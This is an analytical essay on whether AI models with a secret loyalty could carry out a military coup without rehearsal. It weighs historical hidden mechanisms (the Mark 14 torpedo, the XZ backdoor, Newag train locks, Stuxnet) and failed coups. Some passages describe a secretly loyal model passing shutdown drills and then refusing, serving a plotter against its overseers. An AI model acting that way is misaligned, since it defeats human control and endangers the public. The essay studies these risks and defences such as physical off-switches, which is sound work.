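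But even if machines move much faster than soldiers, a coup may not be decided much sooner. Robots may surround a parliament in ten minutes, but the plotters also need the acceptance of ministers, broadcasters and other army units, who will still take hours to decide. Operators who are too late to prevent the first move may be in time to show these groups that the plotters do not control everything. The concern that operators will act too late is strongest where machines can hold power without anyone's acceptance, which would require far more automation than armed forces have today.

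The shutdown procedure may never have been tested either, and it can fail when needed just as the hidden mechanism can. The battery disconnect may have stopped working, the list of people with authority may be out of date, or a software update may have broken the command that revokes access. Directive 3000.09 requires trained operators and a periodic review of their training, but it does not specify how often they must practise deactivating a system.

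### Drills that defenders can run in the open

Unlike plotters, defenders can test their side without having to protect a secret. A plotter who wants 59 successful rehearsals risks exposure 59 times. A military unit could hold a shutdown drill every week and have 59 results in a little over a year, and if a drill failed, it could repair the fault and try again. If an off-switch develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 a year, a drill every three months with prompt repairs keeps the average chance that it has failed to about 1 per cent.

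Drills also shorten the steps that involve people. Operators can learn who is allowed to stop a system, agree in advance on which movements always justify stopping it, and check whether the people they need can be reached by phone at night. A plotter gains most from confusion during these steps, which come in the middle of the race.

Drills cannot easily test for a disloyal machine. A secretly loyal model that recognises an exercise, or has no reason to resist yet, will stop when told to and pass every drill until the day it refuses. This is the safe-to-dangerous shift again, now working against the defenders. They can reduce the problem by practising methods that don't rely on the model's obedience, such as cutting its power, isolating it from the network or having a separate system disable its motors. A successful drill is good evidence about the real event, regardless of the model's loyalty,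 if the switch physically disconnects the motors, but not if it only sends the model a request to stop.

Open drills can also help a plotter inside the armed forces, who can watch them, learn which units respond slowly, and perhaps pass off the first stage of a coup as another exercise. Defenders can limit this by varying the day and the method, and by requiring anyone who claims an exercise is under way to confirm it through a separate channel. If the variations sometimes include cutting the network, changing the credentials or handing a system to a different commander without warning, the plotter also cannot know which of these conditions will apply when the hidden mechanism first has to work.

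## Hidden weapons and code used for the first time

No one is known to have used latent AI control in a real power grab, so evidence about first uses has to come from other mechanisms. Armed forces, intelligence services and, allegedly, a train manufacturer have relied on weapons or code that secrecy, cost or policy kept them from fully testing. Some failed badly, and others worked the first time.

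### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, carried a secret device called the Mark 6 exploder. Ordinary exploders set off the warhead when the torpedo hit a ship. The Mark 6 could also react to the ship's magnetic field, so the warhead would explode under the keel and break the hull.

According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, the Navy tested the exploder only twice before the war, both times in 1926. One torpedo passed beneath an old submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. One success in two trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any reliability from about 1 to 99 per cent.

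Secrecy then kept the exploder away from the people who would have to use it. Submarines did not receive it until the summer of 1941, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, and at first only commanding officers and torpedo officers were allowed to know how it worked. Crews practised with torpedoes, but each one cost $10,000 and the Navy wanted it back, so for exercises it replaced the warhead with a water-filled head that emptied at the end of the run to make the torpedo float. It also set the torpedo to run deep to avoid damaging the target ship. These exercises tested neither the warhead nor the exploder.

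The Naval Undersea Museum explains that the torpedoes ran deeper than set in combat because their warheads were heavier than the practice heads. The exercises had reproduced the submarine, the crew and the launch, but not the warhead's weight. The faults also made one another harder to find, because a torpedo that passed too far beneath a ship gave little evidence of whether its exploder worked.

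The Navy took 21 months to deal with the Mark 14 torpedo's defects. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy officially announced in August 1942 that the torpedo ran ten feet too deep. It ordered the magnetic feature disabled in June 1943, and engineers corrected the contact exploder that September. Before the June order, many commanders left port with the magnetic feature switched on, as instructed, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land.

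Secrecy was only one cause of the trouble. The Navy also had a tight budget and feared using up its small stock of torpedoes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* cites a lack of money for realistic testing before the war as a cause too, and describes the Mark 14 as very reliable by early 1944. But the Navy achieved that reliability by firing at enemy ships for two years and fixing the faults it found, which a plotter with a single attempt could not do.

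### Hidden code that people noticed

The Mark 14 is evidence that an untried mechanism may fail. Whether hidden code gets discovered is a separate question, and the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package used on many Linux computers, provides evidence about it. On 29 March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund warned other developers, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), that someone had tampered with the official releases and that the hidden code could compromise SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two tampered releases to late February and 9 March, and explains that most of the malicious code was disguised as test files.

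Freund found the backdoor by accident while making fine measurements of software speed, for which he wanted his computer to be otherwise idle (*A backdoor in xz*, posted as andresfreund, 2024). He noticed that the login program was using a surprising amount of processing power, even on attempts that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He then remembered an odd error message from his automated tests a few weeks earlier. On his machine, the backdoor increased the login program's startup time from about a hundredth of a second to about half a second.

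The discovery came about five weeks after the first tampered release and, as far as anyone knows, before the owners had used the backdoor against anybody. It shows that a hidden mechanism can be exposed before it is used, even without a rehearsal, if it has side effects that an attentive user can measure. Since there was no known attempt to use the backdoor, the discovery doesn't show that it would have failed on demand.

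A secret loyalty in an AI model would probably not cause a delay like the one at login, because the model performs much the same calculations for each word whether or not someone has trained a loyalty into it. A more likely clue would be the model acting on its loyalty before the intended moment.

Trains made by the Polish company Newag are a disputed example of false starts. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, found that Newag's Impuls trains would not run after it had serviced them, although their computers reported no fault. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), they found code that stopped a train from running after it had spent at least ten days at one of several listed workshops, most of which belonged to other companies. Other code locked a train when someone replaced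 a particular component, or after it had travelled a million kilometres. The researchers found undocumented features in 24 of the 29 trains they examined.

Newag has always denied programming its trains in this way. In December 2023, it blamed the problems on third-party interventions (Notes from Poland, 2023). It later said that an audit it had commissioned from an independent expert did not confirm the locks, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. It has also sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) also reports that Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into the company's practices.

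If the researchers are right, the locks did their basic job very well, because mechanics could not restart the trains. The trouble was in the timing. One train was due for servicing in November 2021, and its software contained a condition that would report a false compressor failure if all three of these were true:

- the day of the month was 21 or later
- the month was November or later
- the year was 2021 or later.

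The programmer presumably wanted the train to fail at any time from 21 November 2021 onwards. But the code tested the day, month and year separately, so the condition was true only in the last days of November and December. The train went in for servicing early and returned in January 2022, when the condition was false because the month was 1. Nothing happened until 21 November 2022, when the train would not run although nobody was servicing it.

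Another lock reportedly triggered too often. According to PC Gamer's account of a conference talk, the researchers said a train would lock if it went more than ten days without travelling at 60 kilometres an hour for at least three minutes. Trains can stand still that long for innocent reasons, so the lock produced false alarms. The researchers said the manufacturer lengthened the period to 21 days and added the locations of competitors' workshops.

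These are problems of activation and selectivity, in code far simpler than an AI model. The condition for Newag's own workshop had an extra switch, presumably for testing, so whoever wrote the locks may have tried them out. Such a test could have shown that the lock stopped a train, but not that a particular train would be early for its appointment. The lock's effectiveness also helped expose it. With six of the railway's longest trains out of service, passengers faced crowding and cancellations, the press took notice, and SPS had a strong reason to hire investigators.

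### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 paper by the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, offers a general explanation of why covert operations so often disappoint. Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to turn it against its owners. People who attempt subversion want speed, intensity and control. Speed is measured from the start of preparation to the effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect with the number of targets it reaches. Control extends to both the system and the effects produced through it.

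Maschmeyer argues that a gain in speed, reach or control tends to reduce the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system and make more mistakes, and those who reach more systems give more victims a chance to notice. Tighter control takes longer to prepare and usually means settling for fewer targets. He allows for rare exceptions when attackers are both unusually skilled and unusually lucky.

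He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all attributed to hackers whom Russia sponsored.

| Operation | Preparation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Hackers disabled computers, but staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Western power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours, until staff switched to manual control |
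| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | The most destructive part failed, and staff restored power in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware spread out of control and cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 per cent |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Malware stayed under control but reached only about 200 targets |

The 2016 attack is the most relevant to an unrehearsed power grab. The same group had caused a blackout in the same country a year earlier, and spent the next 12 months building more ambitious software that could in theory damage equipment permanently. But the hackers missed that the target's control systems reversed network addresses when carrying out commands, so their commands went to the wrong addresses. Their earlier success had given them little evidence about whether the new software would work, and it had also taught the operators how to respond.

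Discovery did not stop the 2015 attack. All the affected companies had found the intrusion months before the blackout, but none of them reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' continued access mainly to luck. The earlier calculation of how long a secret survives assumed that any discovery ends the plan, so it underestimates the chances of a plotter whose opponents ignore what they find.

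The trilemma applies only partly to latent AI control. Maschmeyer writes about intruders who must find weaknesses in systems that other people designed. A principal who trained the model doesn't have to break into it, although the communication networks and command structures around it will usually belong to someone else. Maschmeyer's standard of success is also stricter in one way than a plotter's would be. He judges the six-hour blackout strategically negligible because it had little lasting effect on Ukraine, but six hours could be long enough to decide a coup.

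Maschmeyer also observes that a spy under pressure may behave erratically or defect, so whoever sent the spy never has complete control. He adds that a computer virus can go out of control too, although it has no feelings. A model with a broad loyalty is software, like a virus, but its owner relies on its judgement, as a spymaster relies on a spy's.

### Healey's objections

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Jason Healey (2022) accepts that hackers face trade-offs between speed, intensity and control, but doubts that these limit hacking as much as Maschmeyer claims. He points out that bomber crews face the same trade-offs, so they are not unique to subversion. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers can choose how much of it they need. For example, Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers gave up secrecy for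 speed and reach.

Healey's more serious objection is that Maschmeyer's evidence comes from a time when states were acting with some restraint, and states in desperate circumstances may attempt much riskier operations. He also thinks that counting single attacks understates what one operation can do to thousands of targets. When Russian intelligence compromised SolarWinds software, it gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred. Computer worms have spread quickly because nearly all the machines they reached had the same weakness. An AI model running in thousands of military machines would give a principal the same kind of uniformity.

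Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), distinguishes hidden exploitation from weapons that an army owns. The laws of physics determine what a bomb will do, so its owner can calculate the effect in advance, and the bomb still works if the enemy knows it is coming. A hacker, by contrast, can lose access as soon as the victim discovers it. Maschmeyer accepts that one operation can reach many targets, but argues that larger scale brings a greater risk of losing control. These constraints still apply when the stakes are higher.

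Healey is right that five operations in one country, four of them by the same group, cannot show how desperate people would do. A plotter might accept risks that the Russian government would not, but accepting more risk would not have corrected the wrong addresses in 2016. Desperate plotters are more likely to make an attempt, but their desperation does not improve the mechanism, and they may have less time to find its faults.

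### Stuxnet and the exploding pagers

Two well-known operations produced intense effects using mechanisms that had never been tried on their real targets. Both took years to prepare, as Maschmeyer's theory would predict.

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Healey attributes it to US and Israeli intelligence. According to Maschmeyer, forensic evidence suggests that it took five years to develop. Press reports say that its makers first tried it on replicas of Iran's centrifuges. This private trial was especially informative because a centrifuge that spins at the wrong speed will break in much the same way in a laboratory as at Natanz, and the failure doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

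Tests on the replicas could not show how far the malware would spread. It travelled well beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010. As with the Mark 14, the failure involved something the trials had left out. Stuxnet's spread exposed the operation, but only after the malware had done much of its intended damage.

In September 2024 pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group and political party in Lebanon, exploded almost simultaneously. Two-way radios exploded the next day. The attacks, which officials and the press attributed to Israel, killed at least 37 people, including two children, according to The Japan Times (2024), and injured thousands more. ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain* recounts that Hezbollah's leaders had told members to use pagers instead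 of mobile phones, which Israel might intercept or track. Worldcrunch cites a New York Times report that the Hungarian company behind the pagers was one of several Israeli front companies, which had been operating for more than two years.

Each device only had to receive a signal and detonate a charge, without assessing its surroundings or getting anyone to cooperate. The builders could presumably have set off identical ones in private as often as they liked. Maschmeyer's distinction helps explain the result, because the attackers needed subversion only to get the devices into Hezbollah's hands. After that, they had a weapon whose effect they could calculate. It also didn't matter much if some devices failed.

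Nobody could call off an explosion once it had begun. After the pagers exploded, Hezbollah knew that somebody had tampered with them, but its radios still exploded the next day, before the group could deal with them. An attacker can therefore have time to use a second hidden weapon if the victims need more than a day to work out what else is compromised.

The attackers had much less control over who got hurt. Axios' *Supply chain terror* (2024) describes footage of one device exploding in a market. Some press reports also said Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. If so, Israel was not free to choose the day, even though the mechanism worked extremely well. A plotter in the same position might have to start a coup while key officers were abroad or the loyal systems were under repair.

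### Warheads that nobody has exploded since 1992

The United States has certified its nuclear warheads without explosive tests since 1992. Engineers take sample warheads apart and test their components, and scientists use computer simulations to predict how ageing and replacement parts affect the whole weapon. They check these simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier nuclear explosions.

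If component tests and simulations can support confidence in something as complicated as a nuclear warhead, they might also support a plotter's confidence in an AI model. This possibility is the clearest challenge to the premise that other evidence is a poor substitute for a live rehearsal.

The main difference is that warhead scientists can check their simulations against past explosive tests of complete weapons, including some that disappointed their designers. A principal who simulates a coup has no such record. The scientists also work openly within their own institutions, where colleagues can challenge their conclusions and inspect the same weapons. A conspiracy has to limit how many people know enough to find its mistakes.

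The warheads are also weaker evidence than they may appear, because the country has not used one since the tests ended. Their record shows that careful people will rely on a mechanism without a recent full test, but it does not show that the mechanism would work. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that most of the warheads would explode. In a coup, it might similarly be enough at first for officers to believe that the machines would obey, but they would soon see whether the machines did.

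### Why some mechanisms worked

The successes seem to depend on how the device was triggered as well as on how simple its task was. The torpedo had to run at the right depth and detect by itself when to explode, while the pager waited for a signal. The reported Newag locks were also effective at stopping trains but often did so at the wrong time. Lamerton and Roger found a similar gap between responding to a fixed sentence and recognising the right kind of user.

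A principal could get closer to the pager case by using a clear signal to trigger a very simple response. Making machines stop is much easier than making them seize and hold a building amid confusion. If Davidson is right that a small loyal force might succeed while everyone else did nothing, hidden control that only immobilised the other forces' equipment could be useful and fairly dependable. The sceptical argument is therefore weaker against sabotage of the defenders than against a loyal robot army.

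Testing on a replica helps only with the parts the replica reproduces. Stuxnet's makers could apparently obtain the kind of machine they wanted to break. A principal can test an exact copy of the model but cannot copy the general staff. Earlier full tests help only while the mechanism stays much the same. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's power grid found this when they switched to new software.

The operators' ignorance greatly helped the successful attacks, but a coup can't keep them ignorant for long. Hezbollah's members had no reason to put down their pagers before the explosions, which took only an instant. A plotter's machines have to keep working for hours after everyone has seen them in the street. The Ukrainian blackouts are a closer comparison, because the operators knew something was wrong and could run the grid by hand. They restored power in six hours the first time and 75 minutes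 the second.

### The cases missing from the record

These cases cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar mechanisms exist. A hidden mechanism usually becomes public because it worked spectacularly, went wrong noticeably, or was found by chance by someone like Freund. Mechanisms that nobody used or found are missing from these cases.

Judging hidden mechanisms only by the ones that were discovered would exaggerate their owners' risk of exposure, because those probably have more side effects than undiscovered ones. Freund found the XZ backdoor by chance, which suggests that other backdoors may have gone unnoticed because nobody happened to be measuring the right program.

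Other missing cases would make the mechanisms look less reliable. An owner whose trigger does nothing has good reason to keep quiet, and the intended victims may never learn that anything was supposed to happen. If the researchers have described it correctly, the Newag date condition failed unnoticed in November 2021. The failure came to light only because the same condition took effect a year later.

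Hidden mechanisms will look more reliable than they are if their failures become public less often than their successes. Suppose owners have tried to use 40 hidden mechanisms and half of them worked. If every success becomes public but only a quarter of the failures do, the public will know of 20 successes and 5 failures. The mechanisms will appear to work 80 per cent of the time, although the real figure is 50 per cent.

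Plans that nobody carried out are missing too. Healey mentions Nitro Zeus, a US plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and power grid at the start of a larger attack, as an example of what hacking could do in a real war. Maschmeyer answers that the United States never carried it out, so nobody can know which of those targets it would have disabled. The planners may have had excellent reasons for confidence, or they may have missed an error as small as a reversed address.

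## Failed coups whose networks had never acted together

Coups leave a fuller record than hidden weapons, because an attempt to overthrow a government is hard to conceal once it has begun. *Coup agency and prospects for democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several counts of coups. For his book *Seizing Power*, Singh found 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. About half of the attempts therefore succeeded, although probably few of the plotters had held a full rehearsal, since practising the arrest of their own president would have risked exposing the plot.

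This weakens the view that an untried network will nearly always fail. But the count leaves out plots that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned before anyone moved, and those who did move had presumably judged their chances to be fairly good. An overall rate also can't show which part of an untried network tends to fail, so individual cases are more useful for that.

### Berlin, July 1944

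The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler hid their plan inside Valkyrie, the army's official procedure for using its reserve forces against unrest in Germany, such as a rising by forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht, Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg adapted it so that the same orders would give the army control of the country once Hitler was dead. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes the first message, which would announce Hitler's death and accuse party leaders of exploiting it to seize power. Later messages told troops to occupy transmitters and telephone exchanges and to arrest regional party leaders and senior officers of the SS, the Nazi party's own armed force. Most of the soldiers knew nothing of the plot and would obey because the orders looked genuine.

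The official cover let the plotters check a good deal openly. Every Friday the commanders of the military districts reported the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff. These reports raised no suspicion, but like a test that moves a shutdown valve only a little way and back, they were incomplete. They couldn't show what the troops would do when ordered to arrest the government.

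On 15 July the plotters went further, and Olbricht put the Berlin district on the lowest level of alert about two hours before Stauffenberg could set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Valkyrie Conspiracy's *15 July 1944*, by Olbricht's biographer Helena Schrader, explains that the army needed a head start because the units the plotters needed were farther away than the SS units loyal to Hitler. Stauffenberg had no chance to use the bomb. By the time he telephoned Olbricht, at about 2.20 p.m., the alert had been running for three and a half hours. Olbricht went round the units, inspected them and gave short speeches on the official purpose of Valkyrie, as if he had called an exercise.

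The excuse worked so well that the Gestapo, the secret police, later expressed amazement at it. But Olbricht had no authority to issue the orders, even for an exercise. His superior reprimanded him severely, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted to know what was going on. The plotters decided that they could not send the orders early again and would wait next time until they were certain that Hitler was dead.

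Jander, who heads the documents collection at the German Historical Museum, agrees that the attempt of 15 July turned into a practice run. He and Schrader differ on why Stauffenberg didn't act. Jander says the plotters still wanted to kill Himmler and Hermann Göring together with Hitler, while Schrader says they had already dropped that condition. Jander adds that the practice run showed how much the coup needed Stauffenberg in Berlin. The plotters couldn't fix this weakness because Stauffenberg was also the man with access to Hitler, so five days later he again had to attempt the assassination and get back to Berlin for the coup.

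The bomb exploded at 12.42 p.m. on 20 July, and Hitler survived. The plotters in Berlin received contradictory reports about whether he was dead and started Valkyrie only at about 4 p.m., more than three hours after the explosion. On 15 July, they had issued the Valkyrie orders more than two hours before the expected attack. That earlier alert deprived them of a head start on the 20th, but it did not cause all of the delay.

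Most military districts received the plotters' orders late, along with opposing commands from Hitler's headquarters, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. Still, officers in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders, and troops in Berlin marched on the government quarter. In Paris, the plotters put the Gestapo and the SS out of action for several hours.

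One of their commanders was Major Otto Ernst Remer, who led the guard battalion and had no part in the plot. He followed his orders until he reached the office of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, whom he was supposed to arrest. Goebbels told him that Hitler was alive. Remer asked for proof, and at about 7 p.m. Goebbels put him through to Hitler by telephone. Hitler ordered him to crush the revolt. Remer's battalion obeyed him as readily as it had before the call and surrounded the plotters' headquarters.

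The plotters never gained control of a radio station. At 9.05 p.m., after the radio had announced that Hitler was alive, Stauffenberg was still telling the districts that Hitler was dead. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg around midnight. Jander thinks the plotters relied too heavily on orders being obeyed, though he also considers Hitler's survival decisive. The alert of 15 July could not have exposed that mistake, because nobody sent the units a contrary order that day.

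### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union had much more power at the start. On 19 August 1991 a committee of eight that included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service declared a state of emergency. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them.

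The committee planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. Its best troops for the job were Alpha, an experienced KGB commando unit. In January, Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, in an operation that killed fourteen people, and Gorbachev had then denied ordering it. In August, Alpha's officers balked at the committee's plan. The head of the airborne troops was meanwhile in touch with Yeltsin's side.

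*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's explanation of the coup's failure. Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and the army that the coup committee consisted of decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The committee's members also became almost certain that the troops would disobey, and they called off the assault at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

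Vilnius was about as close to a live rehearsal as a plotter could get, since the same unit attacked a real building and met real resistance. It showed that Alpha could carry out such an attack, but it probably also made Alpha less willing to carry out another, because the men had seen their leaders disown them. Rehearsals can change people in this way, which is not a problem with copies of an AI model.

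The committee never gave the final order to attack, so nobody knows how many soldiers would have obeyed. Some might have. The plotters lost confidence in their network before it faced that test, even though on paper they commanded it completely.

### Turkey, July 2016

On Friday, 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters had reportedly meant to start at 3 a.m. on Saturday, when the streets would be empty. But on Friday afternoon an officer told the national intelligence service that he had been assigned to a raid to seize its chief, and the plotters moved the coup forward to that evening. Soldiers blocked a bridge over the Bosphorus at about 10 p.m., when crowds were still out and almost everyone was awake.

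The plotters took over TRT, the state broadcaster, and had a newsreader read out their statement. Singh, interviewed a week later for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, thought this was a mistake because the statement was anonymous, whereas a general who shows his face on television gives viewers a reason to believe he expects to win. The plotters also left CNN Türk, a private channel, on the air. Shortly after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on it by video call, on a phone a presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go into the streets.

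Soldiers reached CNN Türk later that night. A journalist from the channel recalls in Informed Comment (2017) that the staff held out against them with help from the police, who opposed the coup in the major cities. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the attempt. Steven Cook, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called arresting the president and the prime minister "pretty much Coup 101" and was scathing about the failure to do it.

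The network also failed inside the army. In the best-known incident, a brigadier general arrived to take over the special forces headquarters in Ankara. The special forces commander had telephoned a non-commissioned officer at the base and told him to stop the general, and the officer shot the general dead. The plotters then lost the headquarters.

The government blames the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric who lived in the United States. According to ZNetwork's *Cashing in on a failed coup*, the security services were already pointing reporters towards Gülen two hours into the attempt. Four days later, Carnegie Endowment's *The Anatomy of Turkey's Botched Coup* (2016) described his followers as the widely accepted culprits. Gülen condemned the coup and, until his death in 2024, denied any part in it. Others suspected that Erdoğan had staged the coup, but Small Wars Journal (2025)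 argues that staging it would have needed scores of soldiers willing to risk death or life imprisonment.

If the government is right, this coup attempt is the closest human parallel to a secret loyalty in an AI. Officers would have spent years rising through the army while hiding their real loyalty from most of the people around them, and then acted together on command. The attempt still collapsed within hours, mainly because of people outside the network.

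### Promises in Caracas and a second attempt in Lisbon

A network can also turn out not to exist. At dawn on 30 April 2019 Juan Guaidó, whom the United States and dozens of other countries recognised as Venezuela's interim president, appeared near an air base in Caracas with a small group of soldiers and called on the army to abandon Nicolás Maduro. American officials said afterwards that the defence minister, the chief justice and the commander of the presidential guard had promised to change sides. None did, and the defence minister publicly backed Maduro. They may have lost their nerve or never meant to switch, and Guaidó's side had no way to check their promises except by relying on them.

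Portugal is the counter-example. On 16 March 1974, an infantry regiment left Caldas da Rainha for Lisbon, expecting other units to help it overthrow the dictatorship. None did, and the regiment turned back. The government arrested about 200 soldiers. On 25 April, a movement made up largely of captains and majors overthrew the government in under a day.

The second attempt had a detailed plan, with an objective for each unit, and a better way to start. The plotters arranged for two songs to be played on the radio, the first to signal that units should get ready and the second, after midnight, to signal that they should move. Every unit that heard the second song knew that the others could hear it too, so no unit had to set out wondering whether it was alone. When a government commander ordered a tank crew to fire on the rebels in central Lisbon, the gunner refused.

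The March rising was an unintended live rehearsal. It failed in full view of the government, but this exposure did not end the plan, because the main organisers remained free and could fix the poor coordination it had revealed. The arrests may even have helped, if they convinced the government that it had dealt with the problem. In Berlin, the plotters learned from their practice run that they needed Stauffenberg in two places at once, but they could do nothing about it.

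### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Singh explains such different outcomes by describing a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. He contrasts this with two older views, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side should win, or like an election, which the more popular side should win. Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. Orbach recounts that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side that seemed likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

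Plotters can therefore win by making success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". This is why they try to seize the radio station early and announce that the coup is over and almost everyone in the army has accepted it. If enough officers believe the announcement, it becomes true. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that Singh borrowed here from work on common knowledge. Common knowledge is what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows, and the second song on Portuguese radio created some of it.

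A little algebra shows how an officer might decide. Suppose the officer gains G by joining a coup that succeeds, loses P by joining one that fails, and loses D by opposing one that succeeds. Opposing a failed coup costs nothing. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is the better choice when

p > P / (P + G + D).

Suppose punishment for a failed coup is eight times as bad as dismissal, and a reward for joining the winners is worth as much as avoiding dismissal. The officer then joins only if they put the coup's chance of success, p, above 80 per cent. That estimate depends on what the officer thinks everyone else will do.

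One commander's willingness to join can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose an army has ten units. One will move whatever happens, two will each join once they see two others moving, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first unit moves alone, nobody follows, and the coup fails. Now suppose one of the two cautious units would join after seeing only one other. It joins, which brings in the next unit, and so on until all ten have moved. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical crowd does not. An observer who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the two armies had opposite feelings about their governments.

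Singh's main statistical evidence is that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, which he attributes to their greater ability to make a coup look settled. Albrecht and colleagues found an even sharper divide in their data on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for all other officers. They sorted plotters by political position, not just by rank. They class the Egyptian coup of 1952 as the work of outsiders, although a general took part. They class the 1954 coup as the work of insiders because its leader, Colonel Nasser, sat on the junta by then.

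These figures fit Singh's theory but don't prove it. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that senior officers may succeed simply because they command more force. Another possible explanation, which matters more for latent control, is that senior officers use a better-tested network. A defence minister gives orders through a chain of command that the army uses every day for ordinary business, and needs it to work once more for an unusual purpose. A group of captains has to build its own network, and may never have used it before. Some of the gap between 76 and 29 per cent could come from this difference, although nobody has separated it from the effects of prestige and firepower.

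### Where the theory falls short

Singh's critics accept much of his account but think it leaves out factors that decided some famous cases. Orbach objects that the data begin in 1950 and that seven of the eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. He also thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In 1944 both the plotters and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, however badly the war was going. Once the officers knew he had survived, the plotters' claim that the whole army was with them was no longer believable. Remer, who later helped found a neo-Nazi party, was probably not just picking the likely winner.

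Orbach's other example is Japan. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and held a large area for days. At first senior generals were divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and their support collapsed.

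Seizing broadcasters also doesn't guarantee that a coup will succeed. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing Singh's book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that the Turkish plotters seized TRT, CNN Türk and a major newspaper and still lost. She adds that one of Singh's own Ghanaian cases, a 1967 coup attempt, failed despite the plotters' control of the message when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them. Orbach thinks plotters have little hope of silencing the other side in a country with many television channels and social networks, so both sides have to compete to look like the winner.

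In several of these attempts, the plotters needed the cooperation of people who still listened to the head of state, and one message from him decided the outcome. Hitler made a telephone call, and Erdoğan made a video call. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. Singh would say that such a message changes what officers expect other officers to do. Orbach would add that some people obey a particular leader regardless of who is winning.

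### What a hidden loyalty in machines would change

An AI system loyal to a plotter has no pension to lose and no family for the police to threaten. Its P in the formula above is zero, so it joins at any chance of success and does not need to know what the other units are doing.

This could matter even if machines made up only a small part of an army. Suppose that, in the ten-unit example where the first unit moves alone and the coup fails, a machine force that moves on command replaces one of the two cautious units. Two units now move from the start, the other cautious unit joins them, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have joined. Machines make up 10 per cent of the force, and most of the rest are humans who waited for others to move first. This makes Davidson's suggestion that a plotter might need only a tenth of military systems look more plausible. But the coup would depend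 heavily on that tenth, because if the machine force failed to start, the first unit would be on its own again.

A model with a real secret loyalty would be harder to turn against the plotters than Remer was. He obeyed them only while he thought they spoke for the government, and a telephone call was enough to correct him. A call from Hitler would give a model trained to serve the plotters no reason to stop. But a principal might use an easier method and deceive honest models about who is in charge by forging orders. Like Remer, those models would stop as soon as somebody reached them with convincing proof that the orders were false.

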